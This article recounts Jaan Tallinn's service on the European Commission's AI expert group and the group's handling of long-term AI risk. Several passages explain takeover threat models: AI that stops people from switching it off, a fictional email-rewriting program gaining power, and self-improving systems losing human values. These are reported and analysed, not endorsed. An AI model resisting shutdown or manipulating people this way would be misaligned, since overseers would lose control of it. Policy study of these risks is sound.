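# Jaan Tallinn on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI

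## The expert group and Tallinn's place in it

In June 2018 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, appointed 52 people to advise it on artificial intelligence. Their High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) worked for two years and wrote four documents, of which the best known is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who had helped to build Skype, was a member. By then he was giving money and time to the study of how humanity might go extinct, and he ranked AI high among the possible causes.

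Tallinn, born in 1972, has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu and started out writing computer games with two schoolmates. He developed the file-sharing program Kazaa, whose technology later powered Skype, and sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. He came to AI both as an investor and as a philanthropist worried about its risks. He invested early in DeepMind, before Google bought it in 2014, and served as a director. In 2012 he co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and he also helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. According to a short biography from his time on the expert group, held by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge institute, he was also a partner in the firm Ambient Sound Investments and a donor to other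 organisations in the same field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would qualify only if the survivors could never rebuild. People who consider AI an existential risk mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. No such system existed in 2018, when AI systems were limited to specific tasks such as translating text or recognising faces.

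The worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to, and it applies even if the system has no malice. Engineers cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system towards a measurable substitute. The system may do well by that measure while doing something its makers would have forbidden. If the system is weak, they notice and fix the problem. A system that could outthink them might stop them from fixing it, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch you off, and they might not get a second try.

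### What the Commission wanted

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, published on 9 March 2018, described AI as a business opportunity and a help with problems such as climate change. It also said that AI raised "legitimate concerns that should be addressed to build trust", but the risk of extinction was not what prompted the Commission to seek experts. In April the Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment and use, prepare for changes in work and society, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. Khalil Rouhana, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, opened the group's first meeting by reminding members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in investment. He gave a goal of €20 billion a year after 2020, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018).

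The members were to propose ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and fundamental rights. They were to recommend next steps on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities", which they did in the Policy and Investment Recommendations. They were also to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone, and take its users' opinions into account.

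The mandate did not exclude Tallinn's subject, and the words "safety" and "long-term" seem to leave room for it. But in the call's timetable, the European Commission described the long-term recommendations as "input to inform post-2020 activities", so the officials who wrote that probably took "long-term" to mean the next round of EU programmes.

The group's advice was not binding. According to a footnote in the call, the group's texts would not commit the Commission to any particular follow-up. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) also states that the guidelines had no legal force and were not a substitute for regulation. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the entry in the Commission's register, lists the group as "Informal, Temporary".

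### Who got a seat

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members. It received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 people, as it reported on 14 June 2018 in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*. Applicants could stand in a personal capacity, to represent an interest shared by several organisations, or as organisations that would send a representative. Officials looked for competence in AI or a related field, and the call listed fields ranging from law and labour economics to philosophy and neuroscience. Members served two-year terms and were unpaid apart from travel costs.

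Published figures for the size of the group range from 50 to 56. The Commission's member page of July 2018, which a blogger copied under the title *europa.eu AI* (2018), lists 52 names. By December, the representatives of BMW and the French firm Sigfox had left, as had Lorena Jaume-Palasí of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, and representatives of Airbus and the consumer body ANEC had joined. The draft guidelines still used the phrase "the 52 of us" but listed only 51 people at the back.

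The commissioner Thierry Breton later told the European Parliament that the Commission had replaced members who left from a reserve list and that the final membership was 50. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) lists 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The figure of 56 comes from an EUobserver investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), which counted 26 members from business, 21 academics, six from civil society and three public agencies. It named both Airbus and BMW, although BMW had dropped off the list by the time Airbus appeared on it. So the 56 are most likely everyone who ever served, made up of the original 52, two who joined in December 2018 and two who joined later. Business's share is 46 per cent on either count.

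That share annoyed some members. Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that the number of people from civil society, six, was "very, very low", and complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. The call listed the criteria, but the Commission never published how it had weighed them. Internal documents that the reporters obtained show that it had first intended to include more people from civil society and fewer from companies. Breton defended the outcome by saying that the two main texts covered much more than ethics, so the Commission needed firms of different sizes and from different sectors.

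It is unclear where Tallinn fell in these counts. In July 2018 the Commission described him as "Founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa". In December the group listed him under his investment firm, "Ambient Sound Investment" [sic]. Neither list mentions CSER or FLI, so anyone sorting members by affiliation would have put him with business, alongside Bosch and Bayer. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, however, identified him as an early DeepMind investor.

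The lists also don't show whether he sat in a personal capacity. If he did, he had to act independently and declare his interests, which would be relevant because he invests in technology companies. The Commission refused EUobserver's request for the members' declarations, saying they contained personal data.

### How the members worked

At the first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018, Rouhana announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, would chair the group. Lucilla Sioli, another Commission official, explained that the members would divide into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment, and that three workshops would bring in outsiders. She wanted guidelines that people could put into practice. When a member asked about the scope of "AI", the Commission answered that the group should take a broad definition and not spend all its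 time on the question.

The first workshop followed on 20 September. According to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), people from the reserve list and a few invited experts joined the members. They split into four rooms to discuss what would make AI trustworthy, how to hold its makers to account, and how to get European industry to use it. Afterwards the non-members left and the group met in private.

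By October the two working groups had split into a dozen smaller ones. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides for a two-day meeting in Helsinki, lists four subgroups for the guidelines: core values, implementation, a checklist, and red lines, meaning uses of AI to rule out altogether. Eight more prepared the recommendations, on subjects such as research, data, skills and regulation. Most had two rapporteurs, who collected text from the others and delivered it on 21 October, 16 November and 3 December. The slides also list a fact-finding "help-line" for members, staffed by McKinsey, Accenture and others.

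Even the choice of software caused a quarrel. One member told EUobserver there was disbelief that an EU group on AI might draft its texts in Google Docs. In Helsinki, the Commission made Google Docs optional and required members to use its own document system, CircaBC. It also asked them to write to one another there instead of by email. Any record of who wrote which passage is therefore most likely to be in CircaBC.

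Not every member contributed writing. The Helsinki slides record "low interest" in the subgroups on public services and on citizens. At the next meeting, on 8 November, the Commission told every member to join the core writing team of two subgroups because it needed more written contributions. The instruction is in that day's slides, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (European Commission, 2018).

The group published its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018. The consultation drew over 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and the members presented the final version on 8 April. Their 33 policy recommendations followed in June, at the first assembly of the AI Alliance. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year so that it could try out the guidelines. In July 2020 the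 members finished a self-assessment checklist for companies and a paper on the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, and the group came to an end.

The group's rules called for decisions by consensus. If that failed, a simple majority could decide, and members who had voted against or abstained could attach their reasons to the text. A member with an unusual concern could therefore delay a text or record an objection, but needed other members' support to add a sentence.

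### What the record shows of Tallinn's part

In its minutes of 27 June, the European Commission lists Tallinn, misspelled "Jaan Tallin", among the 44 members present; eight others had sent apologies. Officials had assigned the members beforehand to four groups for the session on ethics and four different groups for the session on policy. The minutes do not name the members of each group or attribute any point in the discussion to a particular member.

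A few of the anonymous points come close to Tallinn's concerns. Somebody asked how the group should handle the progress of AI over time, and the Commission replied that both short and long time scales mattered. In the ethics session, members insisted on human control over AI, and some worried about military systems. These points may not be Tallinn's, since 43 other members were there. Human control in particular is a common demand among people who never think about extinction and just want a doctor or a judge to be able to overrule the software. Neither AGI nor human extinction appears in the minutes.

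These are the only minutes of the group that have surfaced, although under the call, minutes of every meeting were to be published promptly. There are slides from later meetings and a report on the September workshop, which attributes opinions to "some experts". BNVKI's *1st workshop EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from an association of AI researchers in the Benelux countries, reports that all 52 members attended that workshop. This seems to be a loose way of saying "the group", so it is weak evidence that any one member was there.

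His working group is equally unclear. The Helsinki slides list the rapporteurs by first name, and none is named Jaan, so he was not leading a subgroup in October 2018. If he followed the November instruction, he helped write for two subgroups, but no published list shows which.

Members' duty of professional secrecy may explain some of this silence, but it cannot explain all of it, because Weber and several others later described the group's arguments to EUobserver, some of them under their own names. Tallinn is not among the members quoted there.

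On the day the final guidelines came out, CSER noted in *EU ethics guidelines published* that its co-founder Tallinn had been one of the 52 experts and that two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, had "contributed advice" to the group. CSER did not say what they advised or whether their advice went through Tallinn.

Tallinn is listed at the end of the December 2018 draft, along with the other 50 members. The AI HLEG issued the draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points", so his listing does not prove that he agreed with any given line, or that he wanted nothing more in the text. Evidence of what he thought in those years has to come from what he said outside the group.

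## What Tallinn said about AI risk while he served

Tallinn had worried about AI for about ten years when the Commission appointed him. In 2007 he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human civilisation. Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's writings, spent most of a year reading them, and then offered to help. His first cheque to Yudkowsky's institute was for $5,000. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue, he had since given it more than $600,000. He was funding 11 organisations, each with a different approach to AI safety, in the hope that one would work.

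The magazine's reporter joined Tallinn at a conference dinner in Cambridge, where another guest tried to steer the conversation towards the news. "I am not interested in near-term risks," Tallinn told the guest. He described CSER's work on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as "gateway drugs" that might get people to worry about AI. This was an unusual attitude for someone joining a group whose mandate included fairness and the future of work. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and other issues, told the magazine that the near-term problems needed attention first. She said work on some of them, such as biased algorithms, might also prepare researchers for superintelligent AI. Tallinn was less convinced, because he thought superintelligent AI would bring dangers of its own.

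Yet he was already paying for work on near-term risks. In January 2018 he gave Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency worth about $434,000, and in March 2020 he gave it about $316,000 more. The money went towards making current AI systems fairer, more private and easier to understand. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), Tallinn said that seeing how a system works is useful in medicine now and might also make it safer to deploy a system "smarter than us". His investment company owned almost 9 per cent of Faculty, so he was not a disinterested donor. But his concern about safety also gave him a reason to care about transparency, which was one of the expert group's subjects.

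### How AI could get out of hand

Tallinn set out his argument most fully in *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, a July 2019 interview in Palladium with Wolf Tivy, one of the magazine's editors. When Tivy began by raising artificial general intelligence (AGI), Tallinn replied that the danger might arrive earlier, because an AI system would not need every human ability to take over the world. He borrowed the term "transformative AI" from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, for systems powerful enough to do so without being fully general.

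Tallinn's example was a novel, *Avogadro Corp*, about a program that can intercept and rewrite people's emails. It soon has military power, and nobody knows where it is. The program has no body, but it doesn't need one if people follow the instructions in their emails.

Tallinn also gave a real-world example, from a draft he had read of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that Facebook's software was changing its users as well as their news feeds. The company wants clicks, and people with more radical views click more. Software that learns to get more clicks may therefore learn to make people more radical, although nobody asked for that. Tallinn gave no evidence that this had happened beyond Russell's argument, and he doubted that the software was clever enough to count as AI. The example shows how a limited system might pursue the wrong goal, but it doesn't show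 people losing control, because Facebook could have changed the software or switched it off.

By April 2020 he had a way to explain the loss of control without mentioning AGI. In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he described AI as the process of delegating human decisions to machines. A chief executive who wants to get more done has to delegate, and gives up some control each time. Tallinn thought humanity was doing the same, and that there were two things it could not safely delegate. One was the development of AI, because humans would then no longer design the most intelligent systems. The other was the environment, because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, which machines have no need to preserve.

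A chief executive can take back a decision, so the comparison works only if humanity can't. Tallinn's friend Andrew Critch, a mathematician, had made this condition explicit by defining "prepotent" AI as AI that affects the environment at least as much as humanity has and that nobody can stop. Such AI might be too clever to stop, or it might be like the internet, which people could perhaps still shut down, but only with enormous difficulty.

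Hsu objected that some people would say the same of free markets. Tallinn partly agreed, but pointed out that a system with people in it moves at the speed of human thought, and that silicon might be up to a billion times faster. Changes to the climate that now take a century could happen in a day. Hsu thought the shift would be more gradual, since people already rely on computers for some of their thinking.

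Hsu also asked him for the strongest argument against worrying, and Tallinn gave two. The first was that AI might solve so many other problems, including the risk of engineered pandemics, that it would be worth gambling everyone's lives on it. He didn't believe this, but he wouldn't put the chance that it was true at zero. The second, which he called "really crazy", was that an AI might let people live because they would be "very cheap to keep around". Almost all the resources in the universe are outside the Earth, so the AI would give up little by sparing it. But he said that by default the AI would use up as much of this planet as it could to reach the rest.

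### Intelligence that nobody understands

Tallinn thought engineers with enough compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) might build a system that powerful without understanding how it works. His example was evolution, a blind search that produced the human brain. It applied a very simple procedure, keeping the variations that survived, over what he called "one trillion sunsets", or about 2.7 billion years. He called doing the same with computers "pull[ing] an evolution", and he thought people would need less compute than evolution did because they could guide the search.

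Tallinn expected AGI to need one or more conceptual breakthroughs, but it was not obvious to him that a human would have to make them. Engineers were already handing some of the inventing over to software. He mentioned architecture search, in which software tries out designs for other AI systems.

Tallinn called the scenario "totally possible, if not very plausible", then said that it seemed unlikely but that he didn't know how unlikely. He was also undecided on whether deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, would be enough to reach AGI, since people he respected disagreed. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer who understands it, but it took a trillion days of trial and error across a whole planet, far more than any computer could copy. The argument therefore depends on how much of that work human guidance can save, and Tallinn gave no estimate.

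### Why too few people work on alignment

Tallinn told Palladium that "the world doesn't provide incentives to do AI alignment". Companies and governments use AI to get money or power, and neither goal requires them to find out what would be good for people. He found this hopeful, because if hardly anyone had tried, there were probably easy discoveries left to make. He suggested using AI for "preference discovery", meaning research into what people want and what incentives would serve them. He said regulators could see AI going in the wrong direction in various places, but nobody knew the right direction.

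His own account of the industry shows that his claim about incentives was a little too strong. OpenAI and DeepMind both employed full-time safety researchers, and Tallinn vouched for their competence. He thought OpenAI was better placed to listen to them because its founders had cared about safety from the start. He said that Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had no safety researchers and that its culture discouraged the subject, but he was partly repeating what he had heard. He had also put money into both of the labs he praised. Still, the contrast suggests that a lab's safety work depended on the convictions of the people in charge, which are a weak protection if rivals are moving faster.

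He thought racing was a mistake in any case. The podcast *AI in Industry* released an interview with him on 11 April 2019, three days after the group presented its final Ethics Guidelines. According to the highlights in Emerj's *Ensuring a Positive Posthuman Transition*, he argued that competitors waste resources and sabotage one another, so even the winner may end up with less than cooperation would have brought. He said AI could give people access to the rest of the universe, which would have plenty for everyone. He also warned against building today's values into AI permanently, because people's values have changed over time.

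Tallinn's reasoning gives little support to the Commission's worry about lagging behind the United States and Asia, but it would persuade only people who already expect AI to open up the universe, and the officials planning the post-2020 budget did not expect that. Even countries that would all gain from cooperating may each fear that the others will cheat. When asked how cooperation could begin, Tallinn cited nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's idea of a plan in which no step leaves anyone worse off, but he did not say who would draw it up.

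### When he expected AGI

In the Palladium interview, Tallinn gave the 2040s as his median estimate for the arrival of AGI, assuming no other catastrophe stopped progress first. He also put the chance of AGI within ten years (by 2029) at more than 1 per cent.

These numbers date from more than three years before ChatGPT, but opinions were already shifting. Tallinn recalled a DeepMind researcher who had once felt that AGI was at least 300 years away, because he usually had to wait a week for experimental results. By 2019 the researcher no longer thought so. Tallinn's own concerns also became more pressing. In May 2024, he and Hsu discussed acceleration towards AGI and the call for a moratorium in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024).

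The date mattered to him because it determined whether governments could help. If only ten years were left, he said, it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get them up to speed. With 50 or 70 years, slow reforms could do a lot of good, since few people bother to resist a plan that will take decades. He had heard that the campaign to eradicate smallpox worked this way in Africa, waiting for regimes to change where the politics were bad, though he said he hadn't checked. His own median estimate was 20 to 30 years away, between the two cases.

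### Regulating compute

When Tivy asked about regulation, Tallinn's one proposal was that governments prepare to regulate compute as they regulate nuclear materials, and bring in the rules if things began to get out of hand. Algorithms are very hard to regulate, he said, because they are easy to hide and it is difficult to monitor what a computer is running. A large concentration of computers is much harder to hide, because satellites can observe it and the energy it draws. He was not sure that regulating compute was a good idea, but he was "pretty sure" that governments should be ready to do it.

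Tallinn joked that humanity's remaining lifetime might be better measured in computer clock cycles than in years, so every new processor shortened it. Tivy asked whether this assumed that a lack of compute was holding AGI back. Tallinn replied that it did, but only partly, and that faster computers also help people find the missing ideas.

The comparison with nuclear materials is limited because data centres have many ordinary uses. Enriched uranium has few uses outside reactors and bombs, so an inspector who finds an undeclared stock has good reason to be suspicious. Tivy mentioned that Facebook and Google used enormous amounts of compute for their ordinary business, which rules on compute would also affect. He saw this as a possible advantage because computing power was becoming a source of political power. Tallinn was sympathetic, since he considered Facebook an early case of software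 pursuing the wrong goal. But a regulator who wanted to stop only dangerous AI would have to know what the machines were running, which Tallinn had just said was hard to find out.

His argument from evolution creates another difficulty. If engineers can get by with less compute than evolution used, better methods will keep reducing the amount that a dangerous system needs. A compute limit that is strict enough one year may be too loose a few years later, so a regulator would have to keep lowering it. Slowing down the largest projects could still give researchers more time to work on alignment.

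Tivy suggested that a state might one day have to take over AI development, as the United States took over nuclear research in the Manhattan Project. "Yeah, to the degree that you trust government entities," Tallinn answered. Yet his plan relies on those same governments to recognise an emergency and act quickly. They would also have to act together, because he feared that an arms race would make coordination impossible. Preparing early solves part of this problem, since officials who already know where the big data centres are have less to work out in a crisis.

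He took the same approach to pandemics. In *Jaan Tallinn*, an April 2020 interview for FLI, he told Gronlund (2020) that countries should have contact-tracing tools ready to deploy and agree in advance on how to speed up clinical research in an emergency. He thought Covid-19 had shown that it was "myopic and harmful" to dismiss tail risks, meaning unlikely events with extreme consequences.

### No mention of the expert group

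The Palladium interview appeared the month after the group presented its Policy Recommendations. Tallinn had just spent a year advising the European Commission on AI, and the interviewer asked him how governments might regulate AI. He talked about satellites, nuclear materials and whether governments could be trusted. He didn't mention the group in that interview, or to Hsu in April 2020. His membership was public, and the biography accompanying Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020), a talk from June 2020, mentions it.

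Perhaps he thought the group had little to do with the risks he cared about, or he was being discreet because members had a duty of secrecy, or nobody asked. The interviews show what he believed during his term, and that by July 2019 he had a specific idea for regulation. They don't show that he put the idea to the other members, or that he wrote the passage on AGI in the group's December 2018 draft. CSER's researchers were also advising the group, so the passage may have come from their advice. He told Palladium that he was not yet asking for regulation of compute, so he could have held his view on it for his whole term without proposing that the group write it down.

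## What the group wrote about long-term risk

The group dealt with long-term risk in one short passage of its Ethics Guidelines, which members argued about more than anything else in the document. Nathalie Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that they were still debating AGI in March 2019, in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the text. The argument led to changes from the version of the passage they had published in December 2018.

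### The passage in the December draft

The AI HLEG discussed long-term risk at the end of a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI". The first four subsections cover identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The fifth, 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns", is about 200 words long without its footnotes. Members opened it by saying that it had been "highly controversial" among them. They had not agreed on how far its contents were a cause for concern, and they asked the public to comment on this.

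The group started from the fact that every AI system at the time worked in a single domain and needed trained people to specify its targets. It then gave three examples of future developments that might be very unlikely but could do very great harm: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The members called such concerns speculative "by their very nature" and thought they seemed very distant, but still wanted people to keep them in mind and spend money on understanding them better.

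This argument depends on the size of a disaster as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill 500 million people is, on average, as bad as 500,000 certain deaths. But the members also wrote of "black swans", rare events whose probability, according to their footnote, science cannot compute. Without a probability, nobody can calculate that average, and the same reasoning would justify preparing for any disaster somebody can imagine. A reader therefore needs some account of how the harm would happen.

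The members wrote in footnotes that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and that people might have to grant some of them rights. A moral agent, meaning a system that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, might make it hard to keep responsibility with humans. Footnote 20, on self-improving AGI, comes closest to discussing human extinction. It describes a system that can build a more powerful successor, which may then do the same. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values would carry over to its successors. The designers can examine only the system they built. Machines build all the later ones, and each may be harder for people to check than the one before.

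The group added that none of this applied to current AI, including systems that learn from experience. It asked researchers in the field to respect safety conditions and "the ethics of risk mentioned above". The draft has no earlier discussion under that name, so the phrase may be left over from a longer version.

Footnote 20 resembles Tallinn's warning, in his 2020 interview with Hsu, against delegating AI development to machines. In other ways the passage is less urgent than Tallinn's views, since he thought that AGI might be only decades away and that the danger could arrive before AGI did. The footnote on machine suffering fits the interests of another member, the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger, whose work the group cites a page earlier. No source identifies who wrote either footnote.

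### What outsiders told the group

The consultation did not settle the argument. Smuha calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a topic on which the 500 or so commenters contradicted one another. She thought the comments mirrored the split inside the group. Commenters also disagreed about the draft's tone, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic.

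Avin and Belfield mentioned neither the passage nor AGI in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, although CSER's researchers might have been expected to defend the passage. They mostly answered the group's separate request for further methods of making AI trustworthy. They took most of their suggestions from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they co-wrote on what criminals, terrorists and rogue states might do with AI over the following five years.

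They asked the group to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements. A robust system copes with errors and attacks, while a safe one does not harm its users or the environment. They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was both robust and safe.

Their other proposals were practical:

- Developers should use "red teams", groups of experts who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
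- People who discover a vulnerability should have a confidential way to report it.
- Employees who raise the alarm about misuse might need legal protection.
- Researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of a result before they publish it.
- Engineers could try formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will work as intended, which had already succeeded with complex software such as the seL4 microkernel.

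The most far-reaching proposal was to monitor what goes into AI, including hardware, talent, code and data. Avin and Belfield compared this with monitoring fissile materials and chemical plants, though they said only that it might be feasible and appropriate "under certain circumstances". Tallinn used the same nuclear comparison in Palladium that July, when he said governments should prepare to regulate compute. A version of his idea therefore reached the group in writing from CSER, which he had co-founded, though there is no evidence that he contributed to the submission. The CSER researchers were trying to prevent people from misusing AI, whereas Tallinn was worried about AI that nobody controlled.

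They may have avoided AGI for tactical reasons, since the group had just announced that it could not agree on the subject. They also disliked how people talked about AGI. They proposed replacing both the "robot apocalypse" and the promise of an automated utopia with "nuanced narratives" of AI.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, thought the draft was far too gloomy. In *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, it told the group to separate speculative concerns from proven ones and not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It feared that a negative tone would make the public distrust AI and put students off AI careers. It argued that existing laws and companies' concern for their reputations would prevent most harm. It also wanted the group to drop transparency and explainability as requirements.

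The group had already done part of what the Center for Data Innovation wanted on long-term risk by labelling those concerns speculative. The two sides differed more deeply over how to judge harm. The think tank wanted the group to ask whether the next version of a product had fixed a problem, as well as whether an earlier version had caused it. That test is fair for biased recruitment software but doesn't work for self-improving AGI, because the worry is that people would no longer be making the next version. A good record of fixing ordinary software is therefore weak evidence about this risk.

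### What survived in the final Guidelines

In the final text of April 2019, the group kept a passage on longer-term concerns but moved it, along with the other critical concerns, from the first chapter to the end of the document, after a list of the good things AI could do.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the time | Limited to single domains and dependent on human engineers | The same |
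| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text, with a footnote explaining each | In a single footnote, without explanations |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in understanding them | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement | An open admission that members had not agreed | A remark that many people find the examples unrealistic |

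The group dropped its explanation of how a self-improving system might lose human values, so the final Guidelines mention that some people worry about AGI but don't explain why. The group also dropped its call for investment. Regular assessments are cheaper than such investment, and the group did not say who should carry them out.

Smuha's account helps explain this result. She writes that most members accepted that it was important to assess long-term risks, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The group put the point most members accepted in the main text and the disputed part in a footnote.

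The footnote also gained two examples, superintelligence and "transformative AI". Tallinn used the second term in Palladium three months later, but he had not coined it. Its inclusion suggests only that somebody familiar with the literature that uses it influenced the footnote.

### Safety and human oversight

Most of the Guidelines concern requirements for AI systems that already existed. The group cut the requirements from ten to seven and, against Avin and Belfield's advice, merged two of them into "technical robustness and safety". The draft's entry on safety, one of its shortest, defined it as ensuring that a system does what it is supposed to do without harming people, resources or the environment, which is close to a modest definition of alignment. In the final version, the combined requirement also covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.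 This made safety less prominent, although a developer who took the requirement seriously would still have to address it.

Avin and Belfield had more success with their proposals for red teams and whistleblower protection, which both appear in the final text, though other commenters may have asked for the same things. The final text does not include Avin and Belfield's proposal to monitor the inputs to AI.

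Human oversight became more prominent in the final text. In the draft it was fourth in an alphabetical list, under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". The members wrote there that the more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. They also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", that is, when people correct them less often. The final text lists "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements and bases the rule about testing on how much oversight people can exercise. This is arguably a better rule for powerful AI, because a system may have little formal autonomy and still be too complicated for anyone to supervise.

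The group assumed in both versions that people can step in if they want to. The draft recommends a mechanism for "fail-safe shutdown", for example after an attack. The group did not consider in either version that a system might try to stop people from shutting it down, which is the central problem in the argument about extinction.

### Who removed the red lines?

Metzinger immediately criticized the Guidelines in an op-ed for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He accused industry of getting the red lines removed from the document and of using debates about ethics to delay regulation. He praised the document's basis in fundamental rights and called it the best in the world on its subject, but also "a compromise of which I am not proud". He wrote that its "genuine normative substance at the level of long-term risks" had been destroyed, along with that on concrete applications and case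 studies.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) supported Metzinger the day after publication in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He agreed with Metzinger's phrase "ethical white-washing" and said that the two of them had prepared some text together towards the end of the group's work, but that it did not get into the final version. Haggstrom did not say what the text was about or who had rejected it, so his post confirms that Metzinger lost an argument but doesn't show that industry was responsible. It also shows that someone outside the group helped draft text for the Guidelines, which makes it even harder to guess who wrote what.

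The timing gives Metzinger's complaint some support. In October 2018 the group had a subgroup for red lines, but by December the corresponding section of the draft covered "critical concerns". The members had also softened much of its content. In the chapter on fundamental rights, they wrote that citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government. A few pages later, under critical concerns, they objected to general scoring "especially" when it was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose. They asked for transparency in scoring limited to particular areas and, ideally, a way to opt out. They backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

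Smuha, by contrast, writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the divisions among members often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". The group had to work by consensus, so no single interest group could impose its opinion on the others. Every member, including Metzinger, signed the final text, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

She had coordinated the group, which gave her some reason to defend it, but she was also there. Her point about consensus is only partly convincing, because a consensus rule also gives a few determined members a good chance of keeping a sentence out, especially near a deadline. Her remark about the divisions is stronger evidence, although it concerns AGI and does not mention red lines. Both accounts may be right. Companies had an obvious interest in resisting bans on things they might sell, but AGI was not yet a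 product, and scientists disagreed about whether it was worth discussing.

There was also a reasonable case for leaving long-term risk out. Smuha describes the group's task as giving developers and users concrete steps and avoiding yet another list of principles. A company that makes scheduling software for hospitals can test it for bias, but it can do little about self-improving AGI. By this argument, the subject belongs with governments and research funders. But Smuha also notes that a number of laboratories, in Europe and elsewhere, were aiming to build AGI, and advice on the subject would have been practical for them.

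The final Guidelines still contain one general prohibition. In a new section on trade-offs between principles, the group wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. This works like a red line, but it doesn't list forbidden uses, and the people who want to build the system decide whether it has crossed the line.

### The Policy Recommendations

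The group returned to red lines in June 2019 in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, addressed to EU institutions and member states. ALLAI, an organisation founded by three of the members, picked out 15 of the most eye-catching proposals in a summary with the same title. The group wanted a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and limits on automated lethal weapons, and it asked governments not to give AI systems legal personality. It also asked for a dialogue with stakeholders to define red lines, which was part of the work the members had been unable to finish themselves.

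Access Now, a digital rights organisation represented in the group by Fanny Hidvegi, thought this was still too vague. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, it acknowledged that the group had taken up some of the most pressing points from its criticism of the Guidelines, but called for concrete policies in place of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

None of ALLAI's 15 items mentions AGI or research on alignment. This is weak evidence about the Recommendations as a whole, because ALLAI was choosing from more than 100 proposals and might well have left out a line about research funding. The item closest to the reasoning in section 5.5 concerns regulation. The group recommended rules proportionate to risk for AI in general, and a precautionary approach for "specifically risky AI". Precaution here means acting against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will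 happen. The draft had made a similar case for paying attention to self-improving AGI, but ALLAI's summary does not define which kinds of AI count as specifically risky.

According to Smuha, the group also called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the Guidelines. These nominally included the long-term concerns, which were on the same list as citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. For systems with a significant effect on people's lives, the group suggested that the EU consider compulsory traceability, auditing and oversight before use. Traceability and audits would help a regulator find out how a system had reached a decision, but they would not limit how powerful a system anyone could build, whereas controls on compute might.

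## EU law since 2019 and Tallinn's later views on regulation

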